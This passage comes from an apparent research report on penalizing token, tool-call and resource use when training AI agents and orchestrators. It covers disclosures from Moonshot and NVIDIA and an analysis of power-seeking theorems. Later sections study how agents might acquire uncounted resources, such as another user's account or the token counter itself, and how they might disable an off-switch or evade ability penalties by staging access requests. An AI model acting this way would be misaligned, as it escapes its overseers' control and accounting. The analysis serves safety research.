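| GSM8K | 81.7% → 94.3% | 1,564 → 3,362 |
| AQuA, algebra word problems | 79.5% → 86.2% | 1,422 → 2,056 |

The extra tokens came with much higher accuracy, so the cost term did not fail. But a cost term in the reward does not guarantee that an orchestrator will use fewer tokens after training than before.

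A single reward for the whole plan doesn't show which agent was unnecessary. Chen and colleagues address this by changing one detail of a plan, such as deleting a link or giving an agent a smaller model, then running the changed plan and comparing rewards. With ordinary GRPO alone, the orchestrator used 2,543, 3,743 and 3,013 tokens on the three tests. Adding the comparisons cut token use by 10% to 32% and raised accuracy by about one point.

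Some of these tasks hardly need a team of models. On GSM8K, a vote among several answers from a single model scored 93.3%, one point below COLLATOR. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the same method scored 83.9% and COLLATOR scored 84.7%, a difference of one problem in 124.

### What remains untested at scale

These experiments are small compared with the systems that companies describe. E³-Orch used about 27 steps by the end of training. Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5, and 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to May 4, 2026.

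Moonshot reported these figures itself, and Zhang stresses that nobody has reproduced them independently. Of the company systems in the survey, Kimi is the clearest public case of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic describe parallel agents in their coding products, Codex and Claude Code, but haven't publicly disclosed whether they train the coordination with reinforcement learning.

The effect of a charge is harder to predict in larger teams. If one of 300 subagents is useless, removing it barely changes the cost or the chance of success, so a reward for the whole run provides very little information about whether launching that subagent was a good decision. Chen and colleagues' method of testing one change at a time would cover only a small part of such a plan.

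Zhang divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to give a task, how agents communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. None of the 84 works in the survey explicitly trained the decision to stop. This is a serious gap for limiting resource use, because the system keeps using compute, tokens and tool calls until the orchestrator stops. E³-Orch, which came out in September 2026, partly fills the gap. Its orchestrator must either set another goal or declare the task solved, and training acts on that output. It finished in about 27 steps, compared with 36 for a version trained with standard GRPO, but Liu and colleagues don't test the stopping decision separately.

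### Offered capacity and acquired capacity

When an orchestrator starts twenty subagents, it puts far more computing power to work. Starting subagents comes closest to acquiring capacity of all the actions that developers now charge for in training. Unlike a token, a subagent can keep working after it is created, use tools and, in some systems, start further agents.

Trained orchestrators have responded differently when developers gave them more models to choose from. Qian and colleagues added several models to xRouter's list after training. Most were not especially strong at the mathematics problems that made up much of the testing, yet the router began to choose stronger and more expensive models, and its costs rose along with its accuracy. When Liu and colleagues gave E³-Orch a third executor that was larger and more expensive, accuracy rose by about 2 to 3 points on each kind of task.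 Weighted token use rose by about 9% on mathematics and stayed level or fell slightly elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also changed how much context the executors could read, so the comparison isn't exact, but the orchestrator evidently didn't use the new executor merely because it was available.

In both cases the developer chose the models, set the prices and gave permission to use them. Under the distinction drawn at the start, calling a listed model is spending. Acquisition would mean getting an unlisted model, raising the limit on subagents, or keeping subagents running after the task is done. The orchestrator had no way to do any of these in these experiments, so they are evidence only about priced delegation.

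In *E³-ORCH*, a plan counts as valid only if every step names an executor that the orchestrator has permission to use. Without a reward for valid plans, 14.3% of plans broke this rule, even though the prompt listed the permitted names. With the reward, none did. The invalid names were most likely mistakes rather than attempts to get more capacity. Both versions included the charge for tokens, so the direct reward for valid plans, not the charge, kept the orchestrator to permitted executors.

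## What developers disclose about efficiency in training

When a company releases a language model, its technical report may describe a penalty that it applied in training for using compute, tokens or tool calls. Its product documentation may describe a setting that lets users choose how long the model thinks, and its launch post may claim that the model uses fewer tokens or costs less than its rivals. Only a description of the training penalty shows what the company rewarded, because a user setting can work without such a penalty and a model can write short answers for many other reasons.

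### Moonshot's token budgets

Moonshot AI has described a length penalty in three successive reports on its Kimi models. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes the relative penalty whose formula appears above, which Moonshot used as one way to give models that answer briefly some of the skill of models that reason at length.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) instead describes a hard cap on the number of tokens in each response, which applied throughout reinforcement learning and varied by type of task. The training program cut off and penalized any response that exceeded the cap. The report credits this rule with a significant gain in token efficiency but gives no figures with the claim, and its description of the rule omits the caps and the size of the penalty.

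The size would matter here, because Moonshot's training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, so a small penalty stays small.

K2 also differs from the reasoning models used in most of the experiments above. Moonshot tested it without long thinking and capped nearly all of its answers at 8,192 tokens, so its budgets are weak evidence for how to charge a model that writes tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

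The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) deals with such models and reports a side effect of rigid budgets. Models trained under them often failed to use extra tokens when they later had them, and gave cut-down reasoning even on complex problems. Moonshot calls this length overfitting. Its remedy, Toggle, switches the budget on and off every $m$ training iterations:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y)\cdot\mathbb{1}\bigl[\bar{r}(x) < \lambda \ \text{ or } \ |y| \le \text{budget}(x)\bigr] & \text{budgeted phase} \\ r(x,y) & \text{free phase} \end{cases}$$

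Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, $\bar{r}(x)$ is the share of the group's rollouts that are correct, and $\lambda$ is a threshold. In the budgeted phase, a correct answer that is over budget gets no reward if the model already answers that question correctly often enough. The budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers to that question. Moonshot calculates it at the start of training and keeps it fixed.

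The next table shows examples with groups of eight rollouts. The threshold of 0.6 and the budget of 3,000 tokens are invented. In each group, half of the correct answers are 2,000 tokens long and half are 4,000. The cells show advantages, calculated as the reward minus the group mean.

| Right answers | Budgeted phase: 2,000 tokens | Budgeted phase: 4,000 tokens | Free phase: either length |
|---|---|---|---|
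| 8 of 8 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.63 | −0.38 | +0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

When the model solves a question every time, the free phase produces no update, so it doesn't undo the shortening. When the model solves it half the time, the budget doesn't apply in either phase. The alternation matters for questions the model solves more than half the time but not always. With six right answers, the long answer's advantages add up to about −0.13 over one update in each phase, whereas they would total −0.75 over two budgeted updates. Toggle therefore still discourages the long answer, but much less than a constant budget would.

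Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model. Output fell by 25% to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance, and repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. After training only on mathematics and programming, the model also wrote less on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, though its scores were slightly lower. These results don't include a comparison with a constant budget, so they don't show how much the free phase reduces length overfitting.

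A fixed budget stops pushing the model to shorten its answers once they all fit. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model for recommendations, describes a budget that the training program keeps recalculating from the model's current answers to the same request. The program sets the budget at a low quantile of the lengths of the good answers. This budget can tighten as answers get shorter, though a fixed minimum limits how far. An answer that exceeds the budget by half receives a penalty of 0.5, and shortening an answer that already fits earns no extra reward.

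RecGPT's reward multiplies quality by a discount for length instead of adding a bonus for brevity. If a careful answer has a quality of 0.7 and a hasty one 0.5, a bonus of 0.3 for fitting the length budget would put the hasty answer ahead, at 0.8 to 0.7. A 20% discount on the careful answer would leave it ahead, at 0.56 to 0.50. A 40% discount would lower it to 0.42 and reverse the order, so the program also checks the ranking. It weakens the discount where two answers clearly differ in quality, and if it can't preserve their order, it rewards quality alone for that group of answers.

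### NVIDIA's efficiency reward and its thinking budgets

Jayarao and colleagues adapted the group penalty in their translation experiment from a length reward that NVIDIA used for Nemotron Nano in 2025. By their account, it compares only the right answers in a group:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda\, w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is positive for longer right answers and negative for shorter ones, and the weights add up to zero. If three right answers have weights of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, their rewards are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The average is still 1, so the penalty doesn't change the group mean, and a right answer of average length has the same advantage as it would without the penalty. This avoids the diluted length baseline that Peng and colleagues found in simpler penalties. Like other relative penalties, though, it keeps favoring shorter answers however short they become.

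Lucky guesses led this rule to suppress necessary translations. They could cause a similar problem when the rule is applied to length, if a model sometimes guesses the right answer in a few words. But the experiment charged for calls rather than length, so it doesn't show that NVIDIA's version had this effect.

NVIDIA also trains its models to work with a user-set limit on reasoning, and this part of the training doesn't penalize them for using more tokens. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a change to the fine-tuning examples used before reinforcement learning. NVIDIA removed the reasoning from a random 10% of the examples so that the model would learn to answer with thinking switched off. In another 3%, it cut the reasoning short at various lengths and kept the original answer. These shortened examples teach the model to answer from unfinished reasoning but don't reward it for finishing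 sooner.

When someone uses the trained model, the software counts the thinking tokens. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a white paper on the same family, the user can have the software insert the end-of-thinking marker once the count reaches the budget. The model then answers from what it has written so far.

Limiting the number of tokens a model can spend on thinking can raise accuracy without further training. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025), which describes a model that also reads images, tried budgets from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens. The right budget improved results on several tasks, including some on which unlimited thinking had done worse than no thinking. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) compared a thinking budget of about 13,000 tokens with no separate limit on thinking, both under an overall maximum of 16,384 tokens. With the budget, scores rose from 80.3 to 82.8 on MathVista-Mini,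 a test of mathematics with images, and from 67.5 to 70.3 on VideoMME, a test of video understanding. The score on RefCOCO, where the model has to find an object in a picture, rose only from 90.4 to 90.6.

Both reports suggest that the limit stops repetitive loops and shortens long-winded reasoning on simple questions. The budget may also help simply by leaving the model roughly 2,000 tokens for an answer, since a looping model without a budget can use up all 16,384 and never give one. These gains show the benefit of interrupting a model, but they are not evidence about the effect of a charge in training.

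### Effort levels

Many companies let users choose between longer and shorter thinking. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese-language guide to the K2 paper, lists a thinking budget and separate thinking and non-thinking modes among the main features of Alibaba's Qwen3. When Moonshot compared K2.5 with leading closed models, it ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 3 Pro at a high reasoning level and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking.

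A developer can build an effort setting with or without a penalty term. CARE-PO's effort tag changes the penalty per tool call during training, while Nemotron's thinking budget requires only shortened examples and a program that counts tokens. A user can't tell from a menu with "low" and "high" which method the developer used.

The abstract of Moonshot AI's technical report on its latest flagship model, *Kimi K3* (2026), says that the company ran reinforcement learning at multiple effort levels. The effort setting that users control therefore isn't just a limit imposed after training. The launch post, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), says that the model would start with maximum effort as the default and get low and high settings later, and Moonshot's documentation page *use thinking effort* now lists all three.

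*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, describes nine teacher models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three task types (general, agentic and coding). Moonshot then trained a single model to imitate all nine. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, also counts nine teachers. Neither outside account explains how the reward differed between low-effort and high-effort teachers. Moonshot could have used a larger penalty per token, a tighter cap or a different instruction, and these would have different effects on hard problems.

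For OpenAI and Anthropic, information is also missing on the coordination of subagents. Zhang counts product documentation and blog posts as evidence of how a system runs, but as evidence of training only where they explicitly describe a training mechanism. The same rule makes sense for effort levels.

### Why token counts don't reveal a charge

Inferring a length penalty from a model's short answers can be badly mistaken, as Moonshot's comparison of four models shows. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* gives each model's accuracy and average output length on seven tests of mathematics, programming and expert knowledge. The next table averages these figures over the seven tests.

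| Model | Accuracy | Output tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 81.2% | 24,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 77.5% | 28,700 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.9% | 14,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.8% | 17,700 |

K2.5's training included a reward for keeping to a token budget, yet it wrote about 70% more tokens than Gemini 3 Pro. A reader who saw only these counts would probably guess that Gemini was the one trained with a length penalty. A charge makes a model write less than it otherwise would, but people outside the company can't see how much it would have written without the charge. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so the counts aren't exactly comparable.

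Comparing two models from one company isn't much better. K2.5 produced 16% less output than K2 Thinking and was more accurate, but Moonshot had also trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, so Toggle may not account for all of the difference. The test of Toggle on K2 Thinking itself is better evidence.

Claims about monetary cost are even weaker evidence about the training reward. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, at half the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol. On Moonshot's own coding test, K3 scored 4 points below Claude Fable 5 at 38% of the cost. The cost of an answer is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, so a model that uses as many tokens as its rival would still cost half as much if its price per token were half.

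### The disclosures by developer

The table includes two models from earlier sections for comparison. A dash means that the statement describes no charge in training, so an ablation (a comparison run without the charge) does not apply.

| Developer | Model | Date | Kind of statement | Ablation of the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | Training reward, with no cost term | – |
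| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Cost term: a cap for each type of task, with a penalty | No figures with the description |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | Cost term: a budget that alternates with free phases | Results for K2 Thinking, but no constant budget for comparison |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | User control: low, high and max effort, with reinforcement learning at several levels | – |
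| NVIDIA | Nemotron Nano | 2025 | Cost term: shorter right answers earn more than longer ones | Tested on translation calls by Jayarao and colleagues |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | User control: thinking on or off, and a token budget | – |
| JetBrains | Mellum2 | 2026 | Cost term: a penalty on words such as "wait" | Yes, a run without the penalty |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 2025 | User control: a thinking budget | – |
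| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | In use by February 2026 | User control: reasoning effort | – |
| OpenAI | Codex | Up to May 2026 | Product documentation; training of coordination not disclosed | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | In use by February 2026 | User control: extended thinking | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | Up to May 2026 | Product documentation; training of coordination not disclosed | – |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | In use by February 2026 | User control: reasoning level | – |

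A user control over effort isn't evidence for or against a penalty in training. A company that offers effort levels may have penalized length heavily in training or not at all.

### Cost and speed as the reasons for charging

Moonshot justifies its charges by the cost of running the model. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* says that reinforcement learning often makes responses much longer, and that outside reasoning tasks the benefit often doesn't justify the extra expense. The K2.5 report describes its budget reward as a way "to optimize resource consumption". NVIDIA says its thinking budgets let users trade accuracy against efficiency. In these passages, neither company mentions safety or a wish to make the model less inclined to gather resources.

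The same report covers K2's safety training separately. One model wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as violence and fraud, K2 responded, and a third model judged whether the attack had succeeded, without considering token budgets.

Developers can reward restraint directly, and at least one recent project did so while also penalizing length. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs that start from an NVIDIA model, so it is not evidence of how NVIDIA trained that model. In a run on following constraints, a response that scored no better than its group's average lost reward if it exceeded 32,768 tokens, and the penalty reached its maximum of 0.25 at 49,152 tokens. Responses that scored above the average were exempt, which is the reverse of a penalty gated on correctness. Late in the run, the researchers added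 a small penalty for length relative to the group.

In a run on tool use, they penalized long reasoning within a single turn. The penalty began after 6,144 tokens and rose to 0.1 of advantage at 16,384 tokens. If a turn hit its limit before the reasoning ended, its advantage became $\min(A, 0) - 0.1$. A turn cut off in a rollout with an advantage of +0.8 would therefore get −0.1, so success elsewhere in the rollout couldn't offset the penalty.

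The same run had a separate rule for what the agent did. Its reward was normally the share $c$ of the task's requirements that it met, less a deduction for forbidden content. If the agent caused a side effect that nobody had requested, or changed something it had been told to leave alone, the reward became

$$R = 0.25\,c - 0.25$$

An agent that met every requirement would get a reward of 1 if it stayed within bounds and 0 if it caused such a side effect. For an agent that met half the requirements, the side effect would lower the reward from 0.5 to about −0.13. An agent that tried to reach the system behind the simulated environment, or to inject instructions, got −0.25 regardless of how much of the task it had completed. An agent could avoid any length penalty by keeping every turn under 6,144 tokens and still lose its whole reward this way.

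## Whether a resource cost removes the reason to acquire

The side-effect rule in that run reduces reward for the unwanted act itself. A penalty on tokens or tool calls works less directly, by making extra resources less worth having. Sometimes this removes an agent's reason to acquire more, but in other cases the reason remains, and the penalty can even create one.

### The amount worth having

Let $V(x)$ be the chance of success when an agent uses $x$ units of a resource, $c$ the price per unit, and $e$ the agent's endowment, meaning the amount it already has. As with a price per token, diminishing returns make it best to stop where another unit adds exactly $c$. The agent therefore gains from acquiring more than its endowment only if

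$$V'(e) > c$$

where $V'(e)$, the marginal value at the endowment, is how much one more unit would add to the chance of success.

Suppose an easy task has $V(x) = x/(x+10)$ and a hard one has $V(x) = x/(x+40)$, so a 50% chance of success requires 10 units on the easy task and 40 on the hard one. The agent has 50 units. The table gives the best amount to use at several prices.

| Price per unit | Best amount, easy task | Best amount, hard task |
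|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.001 | 90 | 160 |
| 0.004 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.005 | 35 | 49 |
| 0.025 | 10 | 0 |

At a price of 0.004, the agent has no reason to get more than its 50 units for the easy task, but it would gain from 10 more on the hard one. At 0.005, it has no reason to get more for either task. At 0.025, it does best to give up on the hard task. The useful range of prices therefore lies between 0.005 and 0.025, but this range depends on the task. If a task required 200 units for an even chance of success, the agent would do best not to start it at a price of 0.005.

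How much an agent acquires matters to the wider argument about power. Thorstad points out that a tendency to pursue power doesn't show how much power an agent is likely to pursue, and that most people sometimes pursue money. Predicting catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. In this example, any positive price makes a finite amount best, which gives some support to the idea that charging for resources limits how much an agent has reason to acquire.

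That conclusion depends on diminishing returns. If every unit adds 0.01 to the reward no matter how many the agent already has, a penalty of 0.009 per unit leaves every further unit worth acquiring, a penalty of 0.011 leaves none worth acquiring, and no penalty in between gives the agent a reason to stop at a moderate amount.

The marginal test also fails when success requires a minimum amount of a resource. In the earlier example of a problem that takes 10,000 tokens, one more token is worth nothing to an agent with 8,000, but 2,000 more would add more reward than the 0.1 charged for them at 0.00005 per token. In such cases, the test has to compare the reward from the whole additional amount with the total charge for it.

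### Penalties with a ceiling

With a penalty on every token, the total penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh the reward for any success. But many of the penalties developers use are capped and apply only to correct answers. Under Arora and Zanette's formula with $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct answer keeps at least 0.6 of its reward, however long it is.

Suppose an acquisition raises the chance of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The case least favorable to acquiring is one in which right answers lost nothing before and lose the full 0.4 afterward. The acquisition still pays if

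$$p_1(1 - \alpha) > p_0$$

| Chance of success before | After | Average reward before, no penalty | After, full penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent that never succeeds gains from any improvement. If the extra resource raises the success rate to 50%, an agent that started at 20% gains, but one that started at 40% doesn't. Above 60%, no improvement is large enough to outweigh the full penalty. The charge therefore discourages acquisition most on tasks the agent already handles and least on tasks where it usually fails, which are also where extra access or computing power is most likely to help.

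The ceiling also means that the penalty barely grows once use is far above average. A correct answer three standard deviations longer than average loses 0.38 of reward, and one six standard deviations longer loses 0.40, so an agent that is already at three can double its excess and lose less than 0.02 more.

### One cost, many savings

An acquisition that loses reward on one task may still pay over many. If it costs $C$ once and saves $d$ on each of $T$ tasks, it pays when

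$$T\,d > C$$

Suppose an agent spends 4,000 tokens finding a password for a faster server, which then saves it 500 tokens on every task. At a price of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the search costs 0.04 and each task saves 0.005, so the agent recovers the cost of the search after eight tasks. Raising the price tenfold can't discourage this acquisition, because the cost and the saving both rise tenfold and the agent still breaks even after eight tasks. If tokens had no price, the agent would have no reason to look for the password unless it also improved accuracy.

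Many theories of reinforcement learning discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. An endless series of savings of $d$ each is then worth $d/(1-\gamma)$. At the lower price, that comes to 0.05 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, which covers the cost of the search, and to 0.025 when $\gamma$ is 0.8, which doesn't. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, their total value exceeds any one-time cost.

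Most of the training described in earlier sections scores each rollout separately, and the agent keeps nothing it gained in one rollout for the next. Abdelaziz and colleagues, for instance, gave every rollout its own copy of the bank and the shop, so only savings within that rollout count toward $T$. This reduces the agent's reason to acquire, but less so in longer rollouts, because an agent that takes hundreds of steps can use the same password at many of them.

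### Using and holding

Penalties on tokens and tool calls apply only when an agent uses them. An agent that holds a resource without using it is not penalized, so it can gain from having more than it expects to need.

Suppose a task takes 20 units nine times in ten and 80 units otherwise, and the agent finds out which before it begins. Completing the task earns a reward of 1, minus 0.005 per unit used. With 50 units, the agent completes the task in the common case and gives up in the rare one, for an average reward of 0.81. With 80 units, it also completes the rare case, and the average rises to 0.87. The extra 30 units go unused nine times in ten, and they cost nothing when unused. If the agent were also charged 0.002 per unit held, the extra units would cost 0.06, exactly the reward they add, and at a higher rate they would not be worth having.

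Access rights and stored passwords fit this pattern better than tokens do, since an agent can keep them for a whole run without using them. A penalty on use gives the agent no reason to hand them back.

A price also gives the agent a reason to find uncounted resources, as shown earlier, and the gain from them grows with the price. The next table uses the hard task and the agent with 50 units again. It compares what the agent could gain from more units at the same price with what it could gain from an unlimited supply that the training program doesn't charge for.

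| Price per unit | Gain from more units at that price | Gain from an unlimited free supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.64 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 1.00 |

As the price rises, the agent's reason to get more of the charged resource disappears, and its reason to find an uncharged one more than doubles. At a price of 0.004, even a tiny extra cost for obtaining charged units would deter the agent. It might find a free supply through another user's account, a program on a machine that the developer doesn't monitor, or access to the program that counts the tokens. A developer who charges heavily for use therefore needs to be surer that the count includes all use.

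### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several papers try to prove mathematically that agents would seek resources or power. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, calls such results power-seeking theorems. Two of the best known start from different models, and a cost on actions affects them differently.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with Markov decision processes. Such a process has a set of states, a set of actions and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. The number of states is finite, the agent always knows which state it is in, and each state carries a reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward possible. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions $R$:

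$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward an agent can collect from state $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for being in $s$, which the agent cannot control. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a state the agent cannot leave has a POWER of 1/2, and a state where it can stay or move to one such state has a POWER of 2/3.

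The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, meaning at least half of the ways of reassigning any given reward function's rewards among the states. Under certain conditions, an action is optimal for most reward functions in this sense if it leads to all the options that another action offers, or to an exact copy of them, and to others as well.

For example, suppose that going left leads to one final state and going right leads to a choice of two. Rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. The highest reward is on the right in four of them, so going right is better under most assignments. If the state on the left is being shut down, avoiding shutdown is better under most assignments.

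A developer's charge for going right doesn't fit the theorem neatly, because the theorem attaches rewards to states and counts every reassignment of those rewards equally. One could add a state in which the agent incurs the charge, but the reassignments would then move the charge around with the other rewards. The theorem's result holds for most reassignments, while a developer cares about the one in which the charge is where it was put. Turner and colleagues concede part of this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

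We can still hold the charge fixed in the small example and count how many of the six assignments favor going right. The count depends on how long the agent keeps collecting the final reward.

| Charge for going right | Final reward collected once | Ten times | Forever, judged by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.5, once | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 1, once | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
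| 5, once | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.5 at every step | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The right-hand column corresponds to $\gamma = 1$, the setting for the strongest of these theorems. In this setting, optimal policies ignore any reward or cost that occurs only for a limited time, so a one-time charge has no effect, however large it is. A running charge still has an effect, so charging the agent for each step on which it holds extra access would have more effect than charging it once for obtaining that access.

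Seeking power isn't always optimal, even in this framework. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to three possible end states and another leads to two of the same three. The route with more options has a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the other, but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions because it is a detour for the rest. A delay can therefore outweigh extra options that the agent wouldn't use. Turner and colleagues also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

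Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their agent divides its resources among the regions of its world, where its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. It tries to reach the final state of the world that it values most. They ask when the agent would take resources from a region whose condition makes no difference to its goal.

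They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources but never reduces the stock and at some point adds to it, as with solar panels that pay back the energy used to build them. If a cheap lunch supplies what the agent needs to do better elsewhere than it could without new resources, every optimal strategy takes something from the region. A further theorem allows the agent to care about the region's condition, by at most $\Delta u$. All optimal strategies still take resources from it if

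$$U_{\text{with}} > u_{\text{without}} + \Delta u$$

where $U_{\text{with}}$ and $u_{\text{without}}$ are the values the agent can reach elsewhere with and without them. If extra resources raise that value from 0.5 to 0.8, a disincentive of less than 0.3 can't prevent acquisition. This is the comparison in the marginal-value model again, made for a whole plan instead of one unit.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent's utility depends only on the final state, so effort and spending along the way do not directly reduce it, and that unassigned resources stay in the stock without charge. They reason that extra resources are therefore never harmful, which makes acquisition attractive. A charge for using or holding resources would invalidate that inference, but the agent would still have reason to acquire them if the gain exceeded the charge.

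"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" gives a worked example, the "Bit Universe", in which something like a charge for using a resource leads the agent to acquire more of it. The agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1 in the regions that matter to it. Changing a bit uses one unit of energy, and the agent can get a unit by permanently destroying a bit anywhere. As long as there are enough zeros to change elsewhere, every optimal strategy destroys all the bits, or all but one, in a region that doesn't matter to the agent.

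In this example, energy limits the agent as a hard cap would, whereas a charge is subtracted from the reward. If each bit set to 1 were worth 1 and the developer deducted 1.1 for each bit destroyed, the agent would leave the region alone. If the deduction were 0.9, the agent would strip the region as before, because each additional unit of energy is worth as much as the one before it.

For the same reason, Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject the idea that a powerful agent would ignore Earth because space holds far more energy. They argue that the agent would leave Earth's resources alone only if taking them cost more than they were worth. This assumes that returns don't diminish too sharply. If they did, the agent might get so much from space that Earth's resources would add less value than the cost of collecting them.

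Tarsney points out that this model relies on special assumptions, including separate regions and particular rules for how resources grow. He also proves that no measure of power that counts as a convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations the tendency to seek power does not predict which option the agent will choose. A choice between more tokens with less access and fewer tokens with more access may be one of these situations, and charging for tokens would then favor the option with more access.

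### Charging for ability

A developer could instead charge for becoming more able to do things. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty of this kind, attainable utility preservation. The developer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and need not have anything to do with the task. For each action, the penalty adds up how far the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each goal, compared with doing nothing:

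$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward for goal $i$ that the agent could collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The scale is the total ability the agent would have after doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

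The bars in the formula make the penalty the same for gains in ability as for losses, even though nobody minds an agent getting better at its proper job. The penalty covers gains to discourage the agent from resisting correction. If people are about to shut an agent down and it prevents them, its ability to achieve almost every goal goes up, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover this.

The next table compares this penalty with a token price for the two rollouts described at the beginning, one in which the agent works for 20,000 tokens and one in which it asks for administrator access in 200 tokens. It assumes that the access raises the agent's total ability from 10 to 14 and $\lambda$ is 0.67.

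| Rollout | Token price, 0.01 per 1,000 | Penalty on ability |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens of working, no new access | 0.20 | 0 |
| 200-token request for access, granted | 0.002 | 0.27 |

The penalty on ability applies as soon as the agent gets the access, whether or not the agent uses it. The long solution has a penalty of zero only if its tokens don't come out of an allowance that other goals would need. Otherwise, using them would lower the agent's ability, and the agent would be penalized for that too.

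The experiments used small grid worlds, each testing for one kind of side effect. In the most relevant one, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling an off-switch that would otherwise shut it down after two steps. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

| Method | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate pushed into a corner, human bumped into, off-switch disabled |
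| Penalty on ability, with planning | None |
| Same, but charging only for losses | Off-switch disabled |
| Same as the full penalty, but without planning | Off-switch disabled |
| Relative reachability, an earlier penalty on losing access to states | Off-switch disabled, rescued vase put back in danger |

Comparing a charge for all changes with a charge only for losses isolates the effect of charging for gains. The result supports charging for gains, but it comes from a single small test. Random goals worked, and as few as five were enough in the crate test.

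The version without planning failed because it compared outcomes only one step ahead. Disabling the switch at the first step changes little by the next step, since the agent would still be running then either way. With the experiments' settings, the one-step comparison gave an unscaled penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would have given 250. An agent could exploit the same weakness by preparing to gain access later, for example by leaving behind a program that requests it.

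Too strong a penalty stopped the agent from completing the task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and the agent's ability to do anything else, so the reward for finishing was $1 - \lambda$. When $\lambda$ was above 1, this reward was negative and the agent never finished. A penalty of 0.025 had the same effect on the hard task above.

Long horizons are also a problem for this penalty. It compares each action with doing nothing from the current state, so it charges the agent for new access only once. In the table, that charge is 0.27. If the access then saved 0.005 on each task, the savings would equal the charge after 54 tasks.

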